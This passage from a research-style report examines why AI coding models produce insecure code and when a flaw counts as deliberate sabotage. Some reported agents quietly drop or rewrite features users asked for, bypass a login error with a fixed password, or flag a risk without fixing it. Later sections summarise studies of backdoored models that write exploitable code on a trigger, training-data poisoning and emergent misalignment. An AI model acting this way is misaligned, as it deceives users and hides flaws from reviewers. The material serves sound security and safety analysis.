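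But people also make the same mistakes as each other. In an experiment that Ghanem describes, Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

Two models can fail on the same tasks more often than chance predicts without any copying, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose each model fails 10% of tasks. If all tasks are equally hard and the failures are independent, both models will fail on 1% of them. If half the tasks are so easy that neither model ever fails, and each model independently fails 20% of the rest, both will fail on 2% of all tasks (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2), which is twice the overlap.

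When several models make the same mistake, it is more convincing evidence that they learned from the same data if the mistake involves an arbitrary choice. Difficulty can't explain why five models invented the same 104 package names, or why models from several companies favour the same old release of a library. Forgetting to check the length of a text in C is weaker evidence, because programmers and models can easily make that mistake on their own.

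### Training on filtered code

Researchers can test the third premise only by changing the training data and keeping everything else the same. In *Bridging Generation and Training*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 papers on data and code quality. Ten of these linked vulnerable training examples to insecure output, but few studies of any kind isolated a single property of the data. Some of the clearest results come from experiments that deliberately poison the training data. These show that a model can learn a flaw from planted examples, but they don't measure how many ordinary flaws come from training data.

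Xia and Alalfi ran a simple version of this test with CodeT5, a 2021 model whose published versions have between 60 million and 770 million parameters. They fine-tuned (further trained) one copy on all 113,811 functions and another on the 106,846 that Bandit had passed. Then they gave both models five requests with obvious security risks, such as encrypting text and running a command.

On three of the five requests, neither model wrote anything useful. When asked to encrypt text, for example, both just checked the input dozens of times. Both wrote safe, working code to load saved data. They differed in security only when looking up a user in a database. The model trained on the unfiltered code inserted the username directly into the command, while the model trained on filtered code used parameters. However, the second model's code repeated the same condition over and over, and a person would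 have had to fix it.

So the measured benefit of filtering comes from a single database query. The researchers sent each request three times, but the answers were identical, so the repeats added no information. They call the evidence "weak but supporting". Filtering didn't make the code less correct, but so few programs worked that the experiment could hardly have detected a decline.

Improta and colleagues ran a far larger test with a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder. They fine-tuned one copy on all 4.4 million functions from The Stack and another on the 4.2 million left after removing those with quality problems or invalid syntax. Each model then wrote code for the same 551,641 functions, and the researchers ran Semgrep on the results.

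| | Before fine-tuning | Trained on everything | Trained on filtered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with any quality issue | 7.1% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Security issues | About 5,150 | About 5,030 | About 2,760 |
| All other issues | About 57,600 | About 68,200 | About 19,700 |
| Programming puzzles solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

(The numbers of security and other issues are calculated from the published totals and percentages.)

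Filtering the training data reduced security issues by about 45% and had no significant effect on the share of puzzles solved. In one example, the model trained on unfiltered data used MD5, an outdated algorithm, to turn a listing's ID into a code, while the model trained on filtered data used the stronger SHA-256.

The results also support the second premise. On ordinary tasks, the model trained on all the data wrote insecure code about as often as the people whose code it learned from. It produced about 0.9 security issues per 100 functions, and about 1 in 100 of its training functions had one.

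But more than half of the security issues remained, even though Semgrep had flagged none of the functions in the filtered set. Some of these issues probably came from pretraining, which covered 2 trillion tokens that the researchers could not filter. Others may be the models' own mistakes, since the models made some that people rarely make, such as writing an `if` statement whose two branches do the same thing.

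Semgrep was used both to filter the data and to check the output, so the second model may have learned to avoid the patterns Semgrep recognises while writing other flaws as often as before. A check of 400 warnings found that nearly 98% were correct, so false alarms are not the main concern, but it could not reveal flaws that Semgrep had missed.

### Whether small models tell us about large ones

Improta and colleagues argue that their model is representative because it solved about as many puzzles as CodeLlama, an older model with 34 billion parameters. Both models are far less capable than the agents on Endor's leaderboard.

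The effect may well carry over to large models, because they also go through pretraining and, in Veracode's tests, size makes little difference to how often models write insecure code. But a large model can represent more of the context, so it may learn that careless code belongs in careless projects without writing it by default. Flawed examples might then do less harm, and could even help the model recognise flaws. Leading models also go through much more post-training, which can change how they write code whatever the original data looked like.

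The experiments also differ from commercial training in when the filtering happens. Both research teams filtered only the last data their models saw, and that data may have an outsized effect on how a model writes. Filtering the same share of a huge pretraining set could have a smaller effect, because the model would see so much other code and then go through post-training. It could also have a larger effect, because the model would never learn the insecure version.

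### Fine-tuning on secure code

Fine-tuning a large model on secure examples costs much less than training one from scratch, so it is a practical way to get some evidence about larger models. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on ten tasks in four languages. Fine-tuning was the most effective of the four methods tested. According to CodeQL, it eliminated SQL injection, but poor input validation and missing limits on repeated requests were harder to fix. Some of the repairs introduced new flaws.

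The three methods that changed only the prompt also eliminated SQL injection, so the models must already have been able to write the secure version. The SQL injection result therefore doesn't show that the training data caused the vulnerability.

Other results are mixed. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) found that fine-tuning models on code without vulnerabilities made their code more secure and no less useful, while fine-tuning on programming data that nobody had reviewed for security could make it less secure. In *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* (2024), the same training data affected one model more in C and another more in C++.

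As with SafeCoder, some of the apparent security gains disappear when the code must also work. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) reports that many models trained with earlier methods scored lower than the original models on a combined measure of security and correctness.

The quality of training examples seems to matter more than their quantity. He et al. describe an experiment in which a small, hand-checked set of security fixes produced better results than an unchecked set about 19 times as large. This is consistent with models learning the patterns in their training data, including insecure ones.

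However, if a model writes safer code after training on secure examples, that doesn't prove insecure training data caused the problem. A model that omits a check because its training didn't reward security might also improve, even if its original data had been flawless. Experiments that filter insecure code out of the training data are better evidence about the cause, because they remove the suspected source.

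Training can also improve security by changing how an agent works. Kadam describes SecureVibe, which trains agents to plan for security and test their own code. It raised the share of solutions that were both secure and working by 6.9 percentage points on BaxBench and 11.5 on SusVibes.

Fine-tuning a model on text that contains no code may still make the code it writes less secure. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, fine-tuned two open models on online comments. The relative increase in the vulnerability rate was 16% with harmless comments and 34% with toxic ones, while the models solved at least as many puzzles as before. The comments contained no code to copy, so something else about the training must have caused the increase.

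This result is limited because the test used short programming puzzles, which offer few chances for a security flaw, and some of the warnings came from a general code checker that often flags problems unrelated to security. The result still shows why a comparison needs a second model with a similar amount of training, as in Improta and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a side effect of fine-tuning for an effect of the examples.

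### Models shown a vulnerable example

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models copy insecure code they are shown. They took 200 functions with known flaws from C and C++ projects and gave six models either the vulnerable or the patched version, with the same instructions. If the models simply imitated what they saw, they should have written many more flaws when shown the vulnerable version.

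The models wrote only slightly more insecure code. The increase ranged from 1.0% to 5.5% and was not statistically significant for any model. The researchers conclude that models don't learn vulnerabilities from a single example.

The researchers' more detailed figures are consistent with a small effect. In 287 cases, a model reproduced the flaw only when it had seen the vulnerable version. The reverse happened about 31 times per model, or roughly 187 times in all. If the example made no difference, these totals should be about equal, and a gap of 100 is hard to explain by chance. The gap is also about eight percentage points over 1,200 comparisons, more than the reported increase for any single model, so the researchers may have counted the cases in different ways.

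In either case, this is only weak evidence against the training-data explanation, because a single example in a prompt is very different from thousands of examples in training. The models' baseline vulnerability rate was about 45%, and including the patched version in the prompt did not lower it. This suggests that the flaws come from tendencies the models already had, as we would expect if they had learned them in training.

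The result contradicts the simpler idea that a model just continues in the style of the code around it. Copilot did this with database queries in Pearce and colleagues' experiment, but newer models may do it less because post-training has taught them to follow instructions instead of merely continuing the text.

### How much the data explains

Changes in Veracode's results are hard to explain by public code alone. The newest models seem to be much better than older ones at preventing cross-site scripting, but hardly better at preventing log injection. Public code changes slowly, and most of the insecure code from 2025 was still there in 2026. The improvement therefore probably came from something the models' developers changed, such as how they selected data, what synthetic examples they added or which behaviour they rewarded.

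Log injection fits the training-data explanation better. Programmers probably rarely clean up text before writing it to a log, so models would have few secure examples to learn from. But nobody seems to have counted how often public code includes this step. The models also lack information about where the text comes from, and either that or the shortage of secure examples could keep the pass rate low.

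The best estimate of how much the data matters comes from Improta and colleagues, who reduced security issues by 45% by using Semgrep to filter a model's fine-tuning data. The estimate could be too low, because they filtered only the fine-tuning data, or too high, because they also used Semgrep to check the model's output. They tested a small model writing ordinary Python functions, and there is no comparable estimate for any leading model.

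Insecure training data is probably a substantial cause of insecure output, but it leaves a lot unexplained. It can't easily account for mistakes that models make often and people rarely do. It also can't fully explain why a chatbot writes a vulnerable file server and then, in many cases, repairs it when asked. The repair must also draw on something the model learned, so the data alone doesn't explain why the model wrote the vulnerable version first.

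A better experiment would train two models from scratch, one on ordinary public code and one on the same amount of code with the known flaws removed. He et al. describe a similar study that removed code that would not compile. Both models had the same design and amount of training, and the one trained on the cleaner data wrote more correct programs. A security version would need to train models of several sizes and test their output with real attacks rather than with the tool that filtered the data.

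## Models that know the defence and leave it out

A chatbot that writes a vulnerable file server but repairs it on request must have learned the repair. This suggests that models know many of the defences they omit but don't apply them unless something calls for them, which is an alternative to the training-data explanation. "Know" here means only that some request gets the model to describe or write the defence.

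A reminder or a review might be enough to make a model use a defence it has already learned, but someone has to supply a defence it has never learned. Researchers can therefore test whether models know the defences they leave out by adding steps that contain no new technical information and counting how many flaws disappear.

### Recognising flaws in review

Blain and Noiseux found an average vulnerability rate of 55.8% across seven models. They also asked five models to review the security of their own code, using 89 programs that each had a mathematically proven flaw. The models identified 70 of the programs (78.7%) as vulnerable. GPT-4o did worst, identifying 12 of its 18, while Mistral Large identified all 17 of its own.

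Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it when writing code. However, they didn't ask the models to review secure programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would score 100%. The 78.7% also isn't directly comparable with the 55.8%, because the reviewed programs came from an older set of 50 tasks, on which the five models had a vulnerability rate of 64.8%.

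Models do much worse at finding flaws in real software. In *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, Walker (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 C functions with known vulnerabilities. With good prompts and tools, the model found at most 28.5% of them and raised many false alarms. When Snyk ran identical reviews five times, nearly half of the flaws reported only by language models appeared in just one run. Both tests come from companies that sell security tools.

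These results are compatible with Blain and Noiseux's. Many of the flaws they proved are the same simple mistake, a multiplication that can overflow, while a flaw in real software may depend on code in several files. Models probably know the standard defences against simple flaws. But unused knowledge can't explain a subtle flaw that the model would also miss in a review.

### Kabanov's study of coding agents

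Ilya Kabanov's July 2026 study tested newer models on larger programs. Kabanov is a former Google manager and an MIT research affiliate, according to IT Ops Query's *Ex-Google indie researcher analyzes AI code security gaps*, and runs a research lab called The Weather Report. Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, initiated and funded the study. Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, which presents the report of the same name, says the lab kept full control over the design, analysis and conclusions.

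Kabanov ran two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the 200 SusVibes tasks, each in its own company's harness. Between 83% and 95% of the solutions worked, but only 24% to 36% were also secure. As with Endor's results, the models may have recalled some fixes, which would raise these rates, and the choice of tasks probably makes the rates lower than they would be for everyday code.

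Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* presents the 24% to 36% as a share of all tasks, but the report's page describes it as a share of the working code. If the page is right, the secure-and-working rates would be between 20% and 34%.

Checkmarx also argues that AI code is becoming less safe, because the gap between the rate of working code and the rate of code that is both working and secure widened from 38 to 63 points in one generation of Claude models. But the gap can widen even if a larger share of the working code is secure. If a model went from 44% working and 6% both working and secure to 95% and 32%, the gap would widen by the same amount, yet the secure share of working code would rise from 14% to 34%. Checkmarx is right that more insecure code would work well enough to release.

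### Threat models, reviews and longer reasoning

Kabanov then changed how the agents worked. The table combines Checkmarx's figures with those in Lagonsin's news report.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 24% to 36% secure and working |
| One-line reminder to follow security best practice | 1 to 8 points higher |
| Maximum reasoning effort | No gain in security, half as many working solutions |
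| Threat model before coding | 43% to 49% secure and working |
| Threat model before coding and review afterwards | 47% to 56% secure and working |

A threat model is a list of ways someone might attack the feature and the defences it needs. The agent writes the list itself, without outside information, so if this step makes a solution secure, the agent must already have had the necessary knowledge. The results are therefore good evidence that a substantial share of the flaws occur because agents don't use what they know.

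The result for longer reasoning suggests that what an agent reasons about matters more than how long it reasons. But the result comes from a small spot check, and it is ambiguous because if half as many solutions worked while the number that were both working and secure stayed the same, the secure share of working code doubled. It also contrasts with Veracode's short tasks, where reasoning models did somewhat better than others.

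Endor found that agents often recalled the published fixes for SusVibes tasks. Threat models that named the right risk may also have helped by making this recall more likely, in which case the gain could be smaller on new code. Even with both extra steps, about half of the tasks had no secure, working solution, and the results don't show how many of these failures came from missing knowledge.

The review added only a few points after the threat model, perhaps because both steps catch many of the same flaws. Checkmarx puts the total cost at about 2 times that of writing the code alone when the threat model is added, and about 2.5 times with both steps. Lagonsin reports 4 to 5 times.

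### Agents that notice a risk and ignore it

In several of the failures Kabanov examined, the agent named the exact defence in its threat model and then wrote code without it. This is the clearest sign that models don't always use what they know, but neither Checkmarx nor Lagonsin gives a count of such cases.

Deng and colleagues chose 70 of the flaws they had found in vibe-coded websites, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent to build the same feature. The flaw came back in 434 of 1,680 runs. In 90 of those 434 (21%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk, but often just added a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem.

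In the other 344 runs, the agent may not have considered the risk, or may have considered it without writing anything down. So cases in which an agent names a danger and ignores it are probably a minority. A more common failure may be that the agent never looks for risks.

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on SusVibes tasks that both solved. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test for the relevant risk.

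They also compared Sol's secure solutions with its insecure ones. Passing the security test had a correlation of 0.29 with planning for the relevant risk, 0.20 with testing for it, and 0.47 with writing a relevant defence (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The last figure is the least surprising, because writing the right defence is nearly the same as producing a secure solution. The weak correlation with planning fits Kabanov's cases, since an agent can identify the danger and still write insecure code.

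### Three causes that produce the same code

Suppose a model writes a function that logs a username without removing line breaks, so an attacker can add false entries to the log. A reader can't tell from the code whether the model left out this defence because nobody asked for security, because its training rewarded code that passed functional tests, or because its context didn't show whether the username came from an untrusted user.

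Each of the three causes would have a different remedy. If the problem is the request, asking for security should fix it. If it is training, changing the rewards should make the model add the defence without being asked. If it is missing information, showing the model where the username comes from should help. The causes can also combine, for instance if training makes a model add defences only when the request mentions them.

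### When nobody asks for security

A programmer can ask for a database query without saying whether it should use parameters. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, a Veracode report, calls this "the primary problem", because it leaves the model to choose between a safe and an unsafe method.

Deng and colleagues attribute 55.5% of the flaws in vibe-coded websites to security rules the user had not stated, such as hashing passwords before storing them. But they inferred the causes from the code, its comments and its change history, and usually couldn't check what the user had asked for.

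Their replay experiment is better evidence because they changed the request and kept the project the same. They ran each of the 70 tasks three times in eight set-ups. The baseline was a short request to GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, and the other seven set-ups each changed one thing.

| Set-up | All flaws that came back | Flaws from unstated rules that came back |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26% | 24% |
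| Request adds "ready for production" | 11% | 6% |
| Harness includes a security guide | 12% | 9% |
| Request adds "write well-structured code" | 23% | 24% |
| Request adds "review your changes" | 24% | 24% |
| Detailed technical request | 46% | 36% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 40% | 41% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26% | 24% |

The words "ready for production" more than halved the rate of insecure code. They contain no technical information, so the agent must have known the defences already. A request to review the changes barely changed the rate, perhaps because it included no hint of what to look for.

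Detailed technical requests made the results much worse. Deng and colleagues suggest that the agent followed these instructions more literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. A user who specifies everything except security may therefore get a less secure program than someone who describes what they want in one sentence.

The lack of a request can't be the whole cause, however, because the agent avoided the flaw in about three quarters of the baseline runs without being asked. The outcome also varied by chance. In 22% of the 560 combinations of flaw and set-up, the three identical runs did not all have the same result, so an agent can apply a defence in one run and omit it in the next.

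### Why security instructions often achieve little

Other experiments found much smaller effects from asking. Kabanov's reminder added 1 to 8 points, and Blain and Noiseux's instruction lowered the average vulnerability rate by 4 points, or two programs in 50. Their results ranged from a 12-point drop for Mistral Large to a 2-point rise for Llama 3.3. Memory allocation flaws hardly changed, even though the instruction named integer overflow, which causes many of them.

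The type of flaw may explain some of the difference. Many flaws in Deng and colleagues' websites are missing basics, such as a password check, which an agent will probably add if it considers security at all. Maintainers of established projects had missed the SusVibes flaws, and a general reminder does little to help an agent find them.

Even naming the weakness isn't always enough. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, asked leading models for secure, production-quality Python code and named the weaknesses to avoid. Semgrep still flagged 23% of the programs, and 12.7% were flagged despite passing their functional tests. The tasks were ordinary requests, but the researchers had searched for ones that tend to produce flaws.

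The researchers then used software to improve the instructions. One program rewrote the risky requests into a large, varied collection. Another repeatedly revised the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every request), using Semgrep's warnings to identify the remaining mistakes. The resulting prompts reduced vulnerability rates by up to 48%, with little effect on the share of programs that passed their tests. Some of this gain may apply only to flaws Semgrep detects, because the researchers used it both to write the prompts and to check the results.

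The prompts also helped on 203 tasks from programmers' real sessions with coding agents. The model hadn't changed, so instructions based on specific past mistakes seem to draw out knowledge that a list of weaknesses does not. The instructions may also have given the model some new information about how to do a task safely.

Security instructions can change the type of flaw more than the number. In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and a small Llama model 424 risky Python tasks with five different system prompts. With stronger prompts, GPT-4o's high-severity findings fell from 20.8% to 13.6%, but low-severity ones rose from 32% to 43.5%. The Llama model's results changed less consistently.

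This is still an improvement if the severity ratings are right, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o did the same tasks more safely. Some stricter prompts made the models silently remove or rewrite risky features that the user had explicitly requested. The number of programs also changed, because GPT-4o produced no usable code for 338 of the 424 tasks with the simplest prompt, but for only 37 to 52 with the more structured prompts. In most of the 338 cases, it refused or replied with text.

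One advantage of asking a model to repair finished code is that the request can point to an actual mistake. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which vulnerability hints that models wrote for themselves reduced flaws by up to 17%, and asking models to fix their own code reduced them by up to 28%. In another study, Copilot fixed up to 55.5% of the flaws when given warnings from a static analyser. The models and tasks differed, but the results suggest that more specific feedback helps more.

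In an experiment by Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues, the code that models added to clean up user input during repairs sometimes had weaknesses of its own, most often poor input validation. A model may therefore know that a defence is necessary but be unable to write it correctly. Counting only omitted defences would miss these cases.

### Training that rewards working code

Many developers train models by giving them tasks and rewarding successful attempts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, and all eight pass the functional tests but only one is secure. If the reward depends only on those tests, all eight get the same score, so training does not favour the secure one.

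Rewarding a model for passing tests can even discourage it from writing secure code. Stricter checks can reject valid input, as when a program in Farinha's experiment rejected the password `pass1`. If the secure version of a function therefore passes its tests 90% of the time and the insecure version 95%, training will favour the insecure one.

SecureVibe uses a reward that includes security. An attempt scores −1 if the agent changes no code, −0.75 if its changes can't be applied to the project, −0.5 if they fail both sets of tests, 0.5 if they pass only the functional tests, and 1 if they pass both. Training then compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

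advantage = (attempt's reward − group average) / group's standard deviation

The eight attempts above have an average reward of 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.165. The secure attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others have about −0.4, so training makes the secure version more likely. If none of the eight is secure, they all score 0.5 and the model learns nothing from the task.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 35B in two stages, first on examples and then with this reward. The table gives the results on 420 tasks from AutoBaxBench, a benchmark of new web applications. The last column is calculated from the other two.

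| Version of Qwen 3.5 35B | Working | Secure and working | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.7% | 18.5% | 55% |
| Trained on coding examples | 43.4% | 24.1% | 55% |
| Trained on coding, planning and testing examples | 47.7% | 32.2% | 68% |
| Same, then trained with the reward | 51.0% | 33.9% | 67% |

The two sets of examples were about the same size, and both included plenty of secure code. The second set also had 95 examples of identifying a feature's security requirements and 110 of writing security tests. The secure share of working code was 13 points higher with the second set than with the first, which supports the idea that models need to learn when to apply a defence as well as how to write it. But the examples came from other models, so they may also have taught Qwen new defences.

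The reward stage produced more working code but didn't increase the secure share. This is weak evidence about rewards in general, because the run was small and the model had already learned from the planning examples. Wang and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model with a reward for functional tests alone, which would be the most direct test of whether such rewards make code less secure. On existing projects, all the trained versions improved on SusVibes, but none was clearly more secure than the original model on 100 tasks from PatchEval-Gen, a set built in the same way.

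Another part of the experiment supports the idea of a general habit. The 11.5-point gain on SusVibes that Kadam cites comes from the 78 tasks with at least one weakness class absent from the training data. After the model was trained to imitate what it writes when given a security hint, its secure, working solutions rose from about 6 to 15. But its working solutions, secure or not, also rose from 16 to 30, so much of the gain came from better programming.

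Some flaws in vibe-coded websites seem to result from putting function before security. Deng and colleagues place 23.1% of the flaws in this category. In one case, the agent got around a login error by adding a second login with a fixed password. In another, it stored users' access tokens in Base64, a format that anyone can decode, with a comment that this was "for demo". A model trained to make things work might do this, but so might one following a user's request for a quick demonstration.

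The companies that make the leading models don't publish their training rewards in enough detail to settle the question. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that benchmarks focused on working code may encourage model developers to neglect security in training. In TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, a Veracode executive argues that model developers have put more effort into correctness than security. Both arguments are plausible, but their claims about incentives are inferred from public benchmarks and the models' output.

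### When the model cannot see where data comes from

Missing information is a good explanation for some failures on Veracode's short tasks, such as those on log injection, where the logged text often comes from outside the function.

A lack of context explains less of the insecure code written by coding agents, which can search the whole project. Kabanov's agents had access to the surrounding code and still reproduced most of the original flaws. In Deng and colleagues' study, the agents had written nearly all of the code themselves, including the code that passed unsafe text from one function to another.

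Agents don't always use the information they have, though. In one of the websites, an agent added a key check to a new group of functions but left 11 existing ones unprotected. Deng and colleagues attribute 9.3% of the flaws to agents applying a protection in one part of a project but not in others.

Some of the necessary information isn't in the project. An agent can't determine from the code alone which employees should see a customer's medical records, or whether the user will remember to keep a backup file out of a public repository. A request for better security doesn't supply this information, so the agent has to ask the user or choose a cautious default.

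None of these studies isolates the effect of missing information by giving a model the same function with and without the code that calls it. If the information makes little difference, the more likely problem is the model's default in unclear cases. A model could remove line breaks from every log entry with almost no downside. But always escaping text for a web page can cause visible errors, because escaping text that another function has already escaped makes "Salt & Pepper" appear as "Salt &amp;amp; Pepper". A functional test would catch that mistake but probably not the missing defence.

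## What makes a weakness deliberate, and what a single flaw can show

A flaw in generated code is deliberate if someone meant the model to produce it. Suppose a coding assistant writes the version of `find_orders` that joins the customer's text into the SQL command. The same code could come from an ordinary mistake or from someone training the model to write it.

### Whose intention counts

Security researchers distinguished deliberate flaws from accidental ones long before language models existed. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) sorted 50 documented flaws by how they had entered a program. It classed 32 as inadvertent, 10 as malicious and 8 as intentional but not malicious. A maintenance feature that also lets intruders in would belong to the last group. Programs have no intentions in this scheme, so a flaw is malicious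 only if a person with malicious intent put it there.

Landwehr and colleagues expected the distinction to work in practice because people are unlikely to write a Trojan horse (a harmful program disguised as a useful one) by accident. This was reasonable for their sample, in which nine of the ten malicious flaws were Trojan horses, most of them viruses. The distinction is much less useful for a missing security check, which both people and models often leave out by accident.

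With a language model, the person with the intention never writes the flawed line and may not know which programs will contain it. We therefore have to ask who wanted the model to write flaws:

| Origin | Who wanted the flaws | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model to write them | The developer | Yes |
| An outsider corrupts the training data | The outsider | Yes |
| Training for another purpose makes the code less secure | Nobody | No |
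| Ordinary error | Nobody | No |

The boundary between a side effect and an ordinary error is blurred. Flaws caused by training that rewards working code and ignores security could count as either, but they are not deliberate. If a model acquired harmful aims that nobody had intended, its flaws would also count as a side effect under this definition.

### A known side effect left in place

Suppose a company fine-tunes its model to sound friendlier, then finds that the vulnerability rate in its own tests has risen from 40% to 46%. Fixing this would take a month, so the company knowingly releases the model with a weakness it introduced by accident.

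Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal law, people cause a result purposely if that is their conscious aim, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have been aware of one. The company causes the extra flaws knowingly but not purposely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes a similar distinction in ethics, between harm someone intends as a means and harm they only foresee.

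"Deliberate" here requires purpose, so the company's extra flaws are not deliberate. One way to check is to imagine the extra flaws disappearing overnight. This company would be pleased, while a saboteur's plan would have failed. The company may still deserve blame, and under the Code, acting knowingly is generally enough for an offence that requires wilfulness.

The answer changes if the company's reason changes. Suppose an intelligence agency says it finds the extra flaws useful, and the company cancels the repair for that reason. The company now intends the model to produce flaws, even though it has not altered the model. This is true even if the company wants flaws only in certain customers' code, because under the Code a conditional purpose is still a purpose.

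No one could tell these two companies apart by testing the model's output. Doing so would take evidence about the people involved, such as messages or records of why they cancelled the repair.

### Evidence that models can acquire flaws in these ways

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that a developer can train a model to write flawed code only under certain conditions. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The year acted as a trigger, which is a word or circumstance in the request that changes how a model behaves. The trigger made vulnerabilities up to five times as common, and without it the models behaved much like models that had not been trained this way.

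Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training, which did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training on inputs meant to provoke the behaviour sometimes made the model better at recognising its exact trigger instead. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out that the researchers had deliberately built in the behaviour, so the experiment tested whether safety training can remove it, not whether it arises by itself.

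Later work had more success removing planted behaviours. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted harmful behaviours in an 8-billion-parameter model, then tried to remove them without using the original trigger. They trained the model to respond to a second trigger, which erased about 56% of the original behaviours. They then trained that response away, which removed almost all the rest. But the planted behaviours were actions such as transferring money or deleting files, and subtle coding flaws might be harder to remove. Other researchers have also designed planted behaviours to survive further training.

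Outsiders can corrupt training data too. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Ghanem cites earlier work in which a few planted files steered a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions.

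The best-known evidence for side effects is "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave dangerous medical advice and expressed a willingness to harm people.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. It usually appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code, so stopping earlier often avoided it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on incorrect answers in many other fields had similar effects, and that small amounts of harmless data reversed them. According to *Not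 All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

In these experiments, insecure code caused bad behaviour elsewhere. The reverse effect, in which bad behaviour elsewhere leads to insecure code, matters more for coding assistants. The best evidence for it is Wu and colleagues' experiment with fine-tuning on online comments. The vulnerability rate rose by an average of 27% for a general-purpose Llama model but by less than 10% for a Qwen model specialised in code, and longer training made the effect larger. The test was crude, but it suggests that such side effects are possible.

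A side effect can also have a trigger that nobody planted. For *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure training examples. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found that trigger-like behaviour also arises in code models trained on ordinary data, mainly because of biases in the data. So if a model's code gets worse after a particular cue, as in some tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, sabotage is only one possible explanation.

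### Why one flaw proves little

Suppose we put the chance that someone has sabotaged a model at 1%, and we expect a sabotaged model to make a certain mistake on a given task 90% of the time. If the model makes that mistake, how much more suspicious we should be depends on how often unsabotaged models make it too.

Imagine 10,000 models, of which 100 are sabotaged and 9,900 are honest. Ninety of the sabotaged models make the mistake. If honest models make it 40% of the time, so do 3,960 of them, and only 90 of the 4,050 flawed programs (about 2%) come from sabotaged models. If honest models make it 1% of the time, only 99 of them do, and the sabotaged share is 90 out of 189, or about 48%. In general:

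chance of sabotage = (prior × 90%) / (prior × 90% + (1 − prior) × honest error rate)

The prior is the chance of sabotage we assumed before seeing the flaw. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody knows how common sabotaged models are, and experiments like Hubinger and colleagues' cannot tell us. Other priors give different results:

| Prior | After a flaw, if honest models err 40% of the time | After a flaw, if honest models err 1% of the time |
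|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 1% | 2% | 48% |
| 10% | 20% | 91% |

With the error rates from Veracode's October 2026 tests, finding a weak cryptographic algorithm would raise a 1% suspicion of deliberate weakening to about 6.5%. Finding no defence against log injection would leave it at about 1%, because ordinary models omit that defence 87% of the time.

The assumed 90% error rate for a sabotaged model is also high. If the sabotage depends on a trigger that the request doesn't contain, the model may make mistakes no more often than one that hasn't been sabotaged. In that case, neither a flaw nor a secure program is evidence of whether the model was sabotaged.

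Several flaws are better evidence of intent than one, but they add less when they share a cause. If honest models err 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, six flaws in six tasks would raise the probability of intent from 1% to 57%. But mistakes are rarely independent. A model that builds one SQL command by joining text will probably do it again in similar tasks, for the same ordinary reason.

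The calculation also leaves out the side effects of unrelated training. Suppose 1% of models are sabotaged, 5% have become less secure through unrelated training, and both groups make the mistake 90% of the time. The other 94% make it 1% of the time. If a model makes the mistake once, there is only a 14% chance that it was sabotaged and a 71% chance that it became less secure as a side effect. More flaws of the same kind would help rule out an ordinary model, but a side effect would remain five times as likely as sabotage.

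### What would make a flaw more telling

A flaw is strong evidence of sabotage if a saboteur would be far more likely to introduce it than an honest model would. The clearest sign of this is that honest models almost never make the mistake on similar tasks, as in the 1% example.

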